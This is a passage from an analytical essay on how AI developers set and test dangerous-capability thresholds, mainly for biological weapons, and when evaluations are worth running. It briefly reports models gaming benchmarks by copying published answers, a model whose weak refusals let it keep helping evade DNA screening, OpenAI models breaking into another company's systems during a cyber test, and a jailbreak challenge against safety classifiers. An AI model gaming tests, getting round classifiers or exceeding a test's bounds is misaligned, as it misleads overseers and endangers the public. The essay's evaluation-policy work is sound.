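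Such a calculation would need figures that nobody has. Suppose one group a year attempts a biological attack, succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and kills 10,000 people when it succeeds. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If a government would accept at most 500 more deaths a year, a model could multiply the success rate by up to six. With ten attempts a year, the expected toll without AI is 1,000 deaths, and the same limit allows a multiple of only 1.5. Attempts are rare and often secret, so an estimate of their number could easily be off by a factor of ten. Any uplift multiple named as the danger line, such as the fivefold rise that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example, depends on assumptions like these, stated or not.

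Translating a level of ability into a test score requires a further assumption about how well the test predicts that ability. The biology benchmarks showed that scores predict ability only loosely.

### The biology thresholds in the developers' words

The table sets out the current thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Harm |
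|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | None given | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "a well-resourced team" | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | More frequent attacks with known threats |
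| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | "enable" a new threat, or complete the whole process | None given | Possibly "millions of deaths" |
| Google, tracked level | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "significant but not severe harm" |
| Google, critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

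Most of the uncertainty about a threshold comes from its adjectives and adverbs. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. These readings require very different studies. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.01% of novices succeed would take about 30,000 participants without a single success, while Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants.

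Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can also be read in two ways. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a model raises the yearly chance of it from 1% to 1.5%. The model then adds 500 expected deaths a year. This fits the phrase if "severe" describes the attack, but it may not if "severe" describes the expected number of deaths.

The baselines also differ. An uplift study usually compares a model with today's internet, while OpenAI's policy refers to the tools of 2021 and Google's to a world without generative AI. If beginners can find more online now than in 2021, a model could provide little uplift over today's internet but considerably more over OpenAI's baseline. Developers should state which baseline a study used and whether it matches their policy.

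Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The February version described models that could "significantly help" teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current version lowers the harm to the level of COVID-19 but seems to require a more capable model, one that can substitute for world-leading specialists, so it could be stricter or looser overall. According to ConductAtlas, which quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic considers the change a clarification and believes its arguments about earlier models would work under either definition. This is easy to check for models that were far from meeting either definition, but for a stronger model the company would have to make a separate argument for each.

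The revision did make some terms more concrete. For example, Anthropic explains in footnotes that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and that the "small number" of specialists means hundreds. A reviewer can use those details to judge whether an expert study recruited the right people.

### Following a cut-off back to its reason

Developers can choose a cut-off on different grounds. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used the human experts' average of 22.1% as its cut-off on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's comparison level on its own version of the test is 31%, which represents stronger experts. A model that scored 25% on both versions would be above Anthropic's cut-off and below OpenAI's level. Neither figure is based on evidence about how much a novice could do with such a model.

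Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a less familiar test, which has 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. It explained that the model stood in for a novice with AI help, and it had data from novices, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates. But it gave no reason for choosing 80%, which seems high, because if the comparison was with an average expert, a typical expert would presumably do better on only about half of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, or about half, and Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern."

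Treating the questions as a random sample, Opus 4's score of 17 out of 33 gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 68%, so the model would also have been below a cut-off of 70% or 75%. A cut-off of 50% would have reversed the verdict. For any test, a reviewer can check how far the cut-off would have to move to change the decision. If it would have to move further than anyone would seriously propose, the exact choice hardly matters. It matters here because 50% is a defensible choice. Anthropic also warned that the human grading made the scores unreliable, which adds to the uncertainty.

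In a third case, Anthropic wrote that it was unclear what a passing score would be. The test was a set of questions on "creative biology" written by SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test. Anthropic wrote that a poor score would suggest a model could not help to create new weapons, and it settled for treating a score on par with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as weak evidence that the ability was absent. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41 and Opus 4 scored 0.45, each give or take about 0.1.

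A cut-off based on the previous model can drift. If five successive models each score 0.04 higher than the last, every comparison looks reassuring, but the score rises by 0.20 in total. Anthropic recognized this danger and did not use the test as strong evidence. A fixed reference model would avoid the drift, even if nobody could justify choosing that particular model.

### The sixfold buffer

Developers also need a margin between the model they test and the threshold, since models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and a dangerous capability. At the ninefold annual growth in the company's example, effective compute would take about ten months to increase sixfold.

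Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. It explained in its changelog that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer it should require, though it still hoped to do so one day. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. In a review published at the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

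Anthropic had good reason to drop a number it could not support, because a figure measured in compute means little unless someone can predict which abilities the extra compute will bring. But the company still needed a margin, and an informal estimate is harder to check than a number. It could have published its rough estimate as a range, such as "between three and twelve months of progress," and later compared it with what happened.

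Google still has a buffer of no fixed size. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to be reached early enough that a model won't reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Google may change them if progress is too fast for the buffer. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Sometimes that will be correct, because a threshold can be set too low. But the people raising it will already know how high it must be to put the model back below it, so an auditor should ask to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

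### Between low risk and high risk

By 2026, Anthropic had trouble with more than the size of the margin. When it announced its rewritten policy, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its example of the "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Models now scored too high on quick tests for Anthropic to keep arguing that the risk was low, but those scores did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

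Anthropic applied its safeguards in such cases anyway, so the larger problem was political. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak reason for a competitor to accept new restrictions.

A single threshold was therefore serving two purposes that require different standards of proof, and it shouldn't be expected to suit both. A developer has reason enough to protect its own model once it can no longer make a convincing rule-out claim, but a government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry will probably want a rule-in claim.

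OpenAI accepts this asymmetry for individual tests. It sets performance levels in advance and writes that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. The problem is not limited to biology. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

Some of the ambiguity comes from poor tests and some from the wording of the thresholds. A better laboratory trial could measure how many novices a model enables, but someone would still have to decide what share counts as "significantly help." Anthropic mostly blamed the science of evaluation, yet it could settle the wording itself by choosing a number.

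### When crossing the line is expensive

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, blames the consequences attached to the thresholds. As people at the company understood the old policy, a model that reached the higher thresholds for biological weapons or AI research would need protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing or drastically slowing Anthropic's work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company and, he thought, done the public little good, because competitors would have carried on.

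He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and thought it was harming the company's judgment. The new policy requires Anthropic to describe the level of risk in its reports, but doing so doesn't trigger an automatic pause, which he expects to make honesty easier. He also argues that rigid commitments lead people to follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable and neglect its purpose.

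Karnofsky had an interest in defending a policy he had written. But his account of the pressure is fairly credible, because it reflects badly on his own employer and because the same pressure is familiar from any job in which people grade their own work and are penalized for a bad grade. His account also gives reviewers a reason to doubt the rule-out claims Anthropic made while the old consequences were in force. He doesn't identify any decision that the pressure changed, though, so this evidence alone doesn't show that those claims were false.

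The opposing view is that a company under pressure needs tighter rules, because vague ones leave more room for motivated reasoning. Stelling and colleagues provide some support for this view. They scored the safety policies of twelve developers, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left major decisions, including pauses, to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word. Explicit limits also make it obvious when a company weakens them. The scores measure written commitments and involve some judgment, so they don't show that vague policies led to worse decisions.

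Karnofsky grants that flexibility leaves more room for motivated reasoning, but thinks rigid promises have drawbacks that their supporters overlook. He objects mainly to what happens when a model crosses the threshold, while they care about how to tell whether it has, so they disagree less than it seems. A developer could define the threshold precisely and attach a consequence it can bear, such as an outside review or a specific set of safeguards. It would then have less reason to deny that a model had crossed, and would find it harder to do so. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to reconsider automatic pauses, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold vague. If anything, someone who expects pressure on the judges should want the definition settled before the results arrive.

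### Conditions that a study can test

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights proposed a way to settle it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They turned each of the phrases that recur in developers' policies into a condition that a study can meet or fail.

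The first condition concerns participants. When a policy refers to people with a basic technical background, the framework sets a minimum and a maximum for each field. In biology, participants must have completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but must not have finished a life sciences degree. The second condition defines the threat. Before the study starts, researchers specify the type of weapon, the stages of an attack that the plans must cover, and a minimum harm of 100 casualties.

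The third condition defines "material" uplift. Experts grade the plans without knowing which participants had the model. On at least one measure, the difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons and must be at least 10% of the measure's range (ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%). The improvement must also appear in two comparisons: between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it, and between plans before and after participants revised them with the model.

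Gupta and colleagues tried this with 527 participants on an unreleased model. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon added training and filters to address it, retested the model on the same criteria, and found that it no longer exceeded them. With a vaguer standard, it would have been hard to tell whether the model or the standard had changed.

The proposal makes the arbitrary choices visible but doesn't remove them. One supplementary condition is that experts rate at least 10% of a sample of the model's output as expert-level, a figure the team chose in discussion with specialists. The model met this condition for all four types of weapon, with rates from 19% for biological to 69% for chemical. The study assessed only written plans, so it shares the weakness of the other paper exercises. The group sizes in the paper also add up to 531, while the text gives 527.

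A more serious problem is that the ten-point rule can miss large increases in small risks. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 60% would meet the rule, but one that raised it from 1% to 8% would not, although the risk would be eight times as high. In the biology part of the study, the lowest of the experts' average estimates was a 2.6% chance that a plan written with the model would cause mass casualties, so the model could not have raised that chance by ten points, even from zero. Other measures could still have detected an effect in biology, but for rare catastrophes it would make more sense to use the ratio of the risk with the model to the risk without it.

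Requiring two comparisons to agree also makes uplift harder to find. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. That standard is reasonable for a rule-in claim, where the aim is to avoid a false alarm, but too lenient for a rule-out claim, because a dangerous model would often go undetected. In chemistry, for example, the model improved the practical side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but not their science, and the overall finding was no material uplift. A developer should not present such a result as proof of safety, but could apply a separate, more cautious condition to the same data for rule-out claims.

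### What a conventional line is good for

The critics are right that someone chose these thresholds and could have chosen others, as is true of almost any line on a continuous scale. Danger rises gradually with speed, so a town could defend a limit of 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, though a limit of 90 past a school would be a mistake. Nobody proposes removing speedometers because the exact limit is arbitrary. An evaluation score is like a speedometer reading. If a developer loses faith in a cut-off, it can stop using the cut-off and still report the score.

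The critique is stronger against a verdict that depends on a narrow margin, so developers should set each threshold as a band instead of a single line. A result below the band would support a rule-out claim, and a result above it would support a rule-in claim if the test is hard enough. A result inside the band would be unresolved, and the developer would apply safeguards while gathering better evidence.

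Anthropic has already done part of this. For six tests of computational biology in the Opus 4 system card, outside partners helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper bound. Results on four tests were clearly below the lower bound, while many results on the other two were above it. Anthropic and its partners also read the transcripts and found that models had sometimes got high scores by using published answers without doing the analysis. Google also has two levels for weapons, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes are very similar and differ in the severity of the harm. Google can use them to decide how strongly to respond to a risk, but they don't specify how to treat a result that could fall on either side of a line.

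The edges of a band are also set by convention, but a small error in placing one does less harm than an error in a line between "safe" and "dangerous," because a model near the edge moves only between neighboring responses, such as more testing and full safeguards. The band's width should reflect the known error, including sampling error and disagreement between graders. With only 33 questions, a band narrower than about 30 percentage points would imply more precision than the test has.

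Developers should also write down their reasons for a threshold before they see the results. Critics can then check a reason such as "we chose 80% because experts matched one another on about that share of questions," and can more easily judge any later change. If a developer can't give a reason for the threshold, the reviewer should disregard the label "below threshold" and look at the score, its margin of error and how people with the relevant skills did on the same test.

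## Decide whether to drop, keep or improve the evaluation

Every kind of evaluation has flaws, so finding one doesn't settle whether a developer should run the test. A test is worth running if its result could change a decision and the better decision is worth more than the test costs. Doctors use the same rule. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment.

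A reviewer therefore has to know which decision depends on the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify that decision before they build the test, and to ask whether the result will settle it alone or experts will weigh the result alongside other evidence. If a company would release its model whatever the result, even a perfect test can't change that decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that other priorities may override accurate results.

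### What a weak test is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, in any unit. Safeguards prevent that loss completely but cause a loss of 10 themselves. A weak test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

If there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm without safeguards is 20. The developer should therefore pay 10 for safeguards even if it runs no test. If it instead runs the weak test and applies safeguards only when the test flags the model, it faces three expected costs:

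- safeguards on dangerous models that the test catches: 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2
- harm from dangerous models that the test misses: 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8
- safeguards on safe models that the test flags: 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8

These add up to 10, which is what the developer would have paid for safeguards without a test, so the weak test is worth nothing. A better test that catches 90% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, lowers the total to 4.6, so it is worth 5.4.

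If the chance of danger is only 5%, the expected harm without safeguards is 5, which is less than the 10 that safeguards cost, so the developer's default is to do without them. Following the weak test reduces the expected loss from 5 to 0.3 + 2 + 0.95 = 3.25, so the test, which was worth nothing before, is now worth 1.75.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the 60% test | Value of the 90% test |
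|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | No safeguards | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| 10% | Either | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 0 | 5.4 |
| 40% | Safeguards | 0 | 1.8 |

The table doesn't include the cost of running the test. If the weak test cost 2, it would not be worth running at 5%.

The pattern arises because safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10%, and a test has value only if one of its results could move the developer's estimate across that line. If the starting estimate is 20%, passing the weak test lowers it to 10%, which reaches the line but does not cross it. If the starting estimate is 1%, a flag raises it only to about 6%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the range of estimates in which a medical test is worth considering. In this example, the range is 1.8%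 to 20% for the weak test and 1.2% to 50% for the better one.

The value of a flawed test therefore depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards, even a poor test can help, because any dangerous model it catches would have been released unprotected. A developer that would apply safeguards anyway can gain only by learning when they are unnecessary, which requires a test that rarely misses a dangerous model.

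A developer that would apply safeguards whatever its current test found may be right that the test is useless, but it has more to gain from a better test than a developer whose weak test is still useful. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% is worth 5.4 when the chance of danger is 20%, compared with 1.35 when it is 5%.

The test's value also depends on the costs of the harm and the safeguards. If the harm cost 1,000 instead of 100, the weak test would be worth nothing even at 5%, because the developer should apply the safeguards without testing. If the safeguards cost 50 instead of 10, the weak test would be worth 2 at 20%, because the developer would no longer apply them by default. The need to test therefore falls as safeguards become cheaper relative to the harm they prevent.

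The calculation must also include harm to the public. Suppose a developer counted only a tenth of the harm because other people would suffer the rest. Safeguards that cost 10 could then never save the developer more than 10, so no test result would give it a reason to buy them. The developer would see the test as worthless even though it would still be valuable to everyone else.

Nobody knows the true figures for AI, but writing down rough ones is better than asking staff how sure they would need to be. de Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they would treat suspected lung tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%. Calculations based on the harms and benefits put the right threshold at about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by waiting. People deciding whether to restrict a popular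 product may feel much the same.

### The case for fewer tests

Some tests do fail the rule. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study, which found that cancer tests that expose rodents to a chemical for their whole lives were not worth their cost for most chemicals. A careful developer could reach the same conclusion about some AI evaluations.

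A weak test can also do harm by giving false reassurance. At a 40% chance of danger, the developer in the example should apply safeguards, at a cost of 10. If it ran the weak test and removed the safeguards whenever a model passed, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 19. Barnett and Thiergart warn about this false sense of security, but they still think developers should run the tests.

The developer could avoid the loss by ignoring a pass, but that may be hard. A good score in a system card is likely to reassure readers whatever warnings come with it. Dropping the test helps if people then assume that the model may be dangerous. If they are instead reassured by the lack of bad results, they are just as complacent and have lost the chance of a warning. In 2025, several companies released models without reports and with no sign of extra caution, so complacency seems the more likely reaction.

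Gekker and colleagues point out that an oversensitive test can lead to needless restrictions, and that people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

Developers are also short of time. Luca Righetti of METR writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Companies launched four frontier models during Active Site's laboratory trial. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that evaluators can't test constantly in practice.

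In chemical testing, Hagiwara and colleagues found that an early result can be more valuable than a later one that removes more uncertainty. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found that, over short periods, making a test five times faster was worth many times more than making it five times cheaper.

AI models stay current for only months, so the same should apply to them. In the 5% case, suppose the harm and the cost of safeguards are spread evenly over the time the model is in use. If the better test's result arrives halfway through, it can affect only the second half, so the test's value falls from 3.1 to about 1.55. The weak test is worth 1.75 if its result is ready on release day. A developer with little time can therefore reasonably choose a quick, flawed test over a slow, accurate one, but this reasoning does not justify skipping both.

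Righetti agrees that running a laboratory trial for every release is infeasible, but accepts waiting for the next trial only if the developer can tighten its safeguards afterward, which it can't do for models that people can download.

A model far below a threshold is another good candidate for less testing. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. An expensive study of Sonnet 5's research ability would have been unlikely to change that conclusion. But the comparison depended on automated test results for both models, so a developer that wants to skip expensive studies still has to run the automated tests.

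Finally, some tests are themselves dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues exempt medical tests that may harm the patient from their rule, because such a test may not be worth running even when its result could change the treatment. The cyber evaluation described by CSIS also did harm, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. That is a reason to pause such a test until evaluators can contain it.

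### When the safeguards are already on

In the example, a developer that will apply safeguards anyway gets nothing from a weak test. Anthropic was in roughly that position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections before establishing that the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided on this after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. It also wrote that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution"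 if it could not rule out the risk.

This decision was sensible by the reasoning in the example. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They blocked some legitimate requests and used what Anthropic described as a moderate amount of extra computing power, but the harm they were meant to prevent was enormous.

Evaluations still affected the decision. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 improved less on the same evaluations and did not come near the threshold. Without these evaluations, Anthropic would have had to guess which of its models needed the new protections.

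Once the safeguards were in place, they had to be tested. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

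These results are encouraging, but the challenge had the same kind of weakness as a capability test. It used earlier classifiers, and the ones in the released product were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. The questions were about chemical weapons, but the new classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the released system might be less robust than the results implied.

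Measuring the safeguards also required measuring the model's ability. Anthropic compared the answers people extracted with answers from a version of the model that didn't refuse, to see how much useful detail got through. The extracted answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions, though probably in large part because people moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. Without the unrestricted version, Anthropic could have counted the successful attacks but not judged how useful the extracted answers were.

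Anthropic also designed its safeguards on the assumption that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on stopping attacks that work reliably across many questions. It admitted that the safeguards gave weaker protection if a little advice was enough. A study that found large uplift from a single afternoon with the model would have given Anthropic a reason to redesign the safeguards, even though they were already on. Tests of ability also matter for the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers, because those customers have access to more of the model's abilities.

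Anthropic's policy at the time also required it to check whether Opus 4 needed even stronger protection, and the company ruled out the next level. In April 2026, long after the safeguards were in place, Anthropic still ran two uplift trials on Mythos Preview and tested it against both biological thresholds. By June, Anthropic called its conclusion that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."

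Testing is worth more at this higher threshold than at the lower one because the safeguards would cost more. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had introduced the 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost, but that the stronger ones it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A developer can add a cheap safeguard as a precaution, but it is much less likely to add one that could halt its business, so it needs good evidence about whether the model requires it.

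The remaining use for tests was to find out whether Anthropic could turn the safeguards off again. Anthropic said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was below the threshold. A weak test can't help with that decision, because a result below the threshold would not be convincing enough. By February 2026, even the wet-lab trial had not settled the question, and the safeguards were still on.

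A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore reasonably drop its quick quizzes for the lower biological threshold if it doesn't need them to compare models. It would still need to test its safeguards and test whether its models reach the next threshold, and having precautionary safeguards in place frees staff for that work.

### What testing costs

The wet-lab trial was more realistic than LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which are both sets of questions, yet it cost less than LAB-Bench. According to METR's Righetti, the trial cost $1.9 million, LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million.

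This comparison is a little unfair to the benchmarks, since a developer can run the same questions on every new model. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, so the costs per year are closer than they look. Also, most of a trial's cost is fixed, so once a team has recruited its participants, it can add another model fairly easily.

The trial's cost is small for a leading developer. Perrigo reported that Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year in May 2025, so the whole trial cost about eight hours' revenue. Even a slight reduction in risk could justify that expense. For an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, the trial would break even if it led to decisions that lowered the attack's probability by 0.19 percentage points. For $100 billion of damage, a reduction of about 0.002 percentage points would be enough.

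Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial took four people more than a year of work, including ethics approval, pilot tests and recruitment. The best version of the argument that evaluations use too many resources is that these people could have been doing other work. A developer that makes this argument should be able to name that work. The rule supports cancelling a weak test so that the same specialists can build a better one, but a developer that moves them to unrelated work is choosing to know less about its models' dangerous capabilities.

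### A test that found no jump in ability

SecureBio's autumn 2026 assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra looks like a test OpenAI could have skipped. OpenAI already had biological safeguards, and SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's abilities rather than a clear jump. One task measures whether a model can evade the screening DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

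But the same task exposed a fault in the new model's refusal training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that block them. SecureBio tested a version with the classifiers off to see the effect of the training alone. Earlier models had refused every request on this task under those conditions, while the new one refused 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which reduces the immediate risk but could still teach someone a method that works on the dangerous sequence.

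SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request on the task even without the classifiers. The company released the model on November 17. The schedule was short, but it left enough time to run a useful test and fix the problems it revealed.

The significance of this is limited. With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every request on the task throughout the assessment, so the fault would have mattered only if someone got past the classifiers or had special access without them. OpenAI might also have found the problem itself. And a clever jailbreak may still work on a model that refuses every request on one benchmark.

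OpenAI could have discovered the missing refusals with a refusal test alone, which partly supports someone who wants fewer capability tests. But missing refusals are serious only if the model is able to help, and the score of 69.8% showed that it was. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. A willing model may be safe to release if it lacks the dangerous ability, and a capable one may be safe behind restrictions if it reliably refuses. A model that is both willing and capable needs stronger protection before release, and identifying it takes both kinds of test.

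SecureBio had also found weak refusals before. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Under the rule, both assessments could be worthwhile even if the ability scores stayed flat, because they might change which version of a model the company released.

### Does the developer doubt good news as well?

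A developer can make any of these arguments sincerely and still apply it only to results it dislikes. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic under its old policy makes this a realistic worry. So when a developer says that a test is unreliable, a reviewer should check whether the developer doubted the test as much when the results were favorable.

A developer has to apply the same beliefs about a test to high and low scores, but those scores may deserve different weight. Poor elicitation mostly undermines low scores, and a poor proxy can make a high score look more alarming than it is.

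In the earlier example, where the chance of danger is 20%, a flag from the weak test should raise the estimate to 60%, and a pass should lower it to 10%. Suppose the test flags a model and the developer objects that the test flags half of all safe models, not just 10%. If so, the flag should raise the estimate only to 23%, but a pass would lower it only to 17%. The developer's objection therefore also removes most of the reassurance from every earlier model that passed.

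The auditor can look for this in the developer's records. If they show that the developer raised the objection before the result, or when an earlier model passed, it is probably sincere. If the developer found the flaw only after the test flagged a model, the flaw may still be real, but the auditor should ask which past claims ruling out a dangerous capability relied on the same test and whether the developer has withdrawn them.

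Some developers have done well by this standard. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on one of the tests that OpenAI retired in September 2026, so the company gave up a reassuring result. Anthropic kept its safeguards on after the wet-lab trial, although it could have presented the lack of a significant effect as good news. The Deloitte test of Opus 4 is a less clear case, because nobody can know whether Anthropic would have accepted an alarming score from grading it considered unreliable.

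Selective doubt can also look like extra care, as when a developer repeats every test that flags a model, accepts the second result, and never repeats a test that the model passes. If the two results are independent, a test that catches 60% of dangerous models would then catch only 36%, because it has to flag each one twice. If the developer instead repeated only the passes and acted on a flag from either run, the test would catch 84%, but it would also raise more false alarms. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including those the developer replaced, and for the rule the developer used to decide which tests to repeat.

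## Specify what replaces a dropped evaluation

A developer with a good reason to drop a test still has to decide what to run instead and what to tell everyone else. Often the problem is time, because a laboratory trial takes months and the quick tests that fit a release schedule no longer rule out much by themselves. The developer can run both kinds on separate schedules and use the results of the slow trials to interpret the quick tests.

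### Quick tests for every release, human trials twice a year

Luca Righetti of METR proposed that developers keep running benchmarks on every model, and that a separate series of randomized trials show what the scores mean for real users. There might be two trials a year at first, each covering several models. Companies could pool money for the trials, or government institutes could run them.

Suppose a January trial finds that a model scoring 55% on a quick troubleshooting test barely helps novices. If a model released in March scores 57%, the January result is decent evidence about that model. If a model released in May scores 75%, no trial has covered a model that good, so nobody knows how much it would help them. The developer should strengthen its safeguards as a precaution and bring the next trial forward. This works only if the quick test is hard enough that more capable models still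 score higher.

Even with two trials a year, the evidence would be somewhat old, because a trial can include only the models available when it starts. If the trial takes eight weeks and the analysis another eight, those models will be about four months old when the results arrive and about ten months old when the next results do. Active Site began its trial in June 2025 and reported results in February 2026. At that speed, the models would be 8 to 14 months old, so faster analysis matters as much as frequent trials. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out.

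He limits the proposal to releases whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after a bad result. Even then, a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are very high or the next trial is too far off.

Open-weight releases, which anyone can download, don't meet this condition. A company could offer the model through its own interface first and publish the weights after the trial. If its models trail the best closed ones by several months, the wait may be short, because a trial may already have covered a closed model of similar ability.

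The same schedule could work outside biology. In cybersecurity, the slow test might be an attack on a practice network with live defenders. For automated research, it might be an outside study of the company's own pace, like METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic.

### Do company reports explain their conclusions?

Outsiders can't judge a substitute test unless the developer explains how it interprets the result. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, complained in 2025 that companies rarely explained this. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't explain why they hadn't already reached that point. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison.

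One of his examples is Anthropic's LAB-Bench evaluation. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company called the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, it used the test again and wrote that its new models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier assessment.

Stein-Perlman also criticized the companies' elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, while the previous model had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. He accepted that better elicitation would be costly, but thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He doubted that the results affected companies' decisions much. That now looks too pessimistic, since test results contributed to Anthropic's decisions to add safeguards to Claude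 Opus 4 and restrict Mythos Preview.

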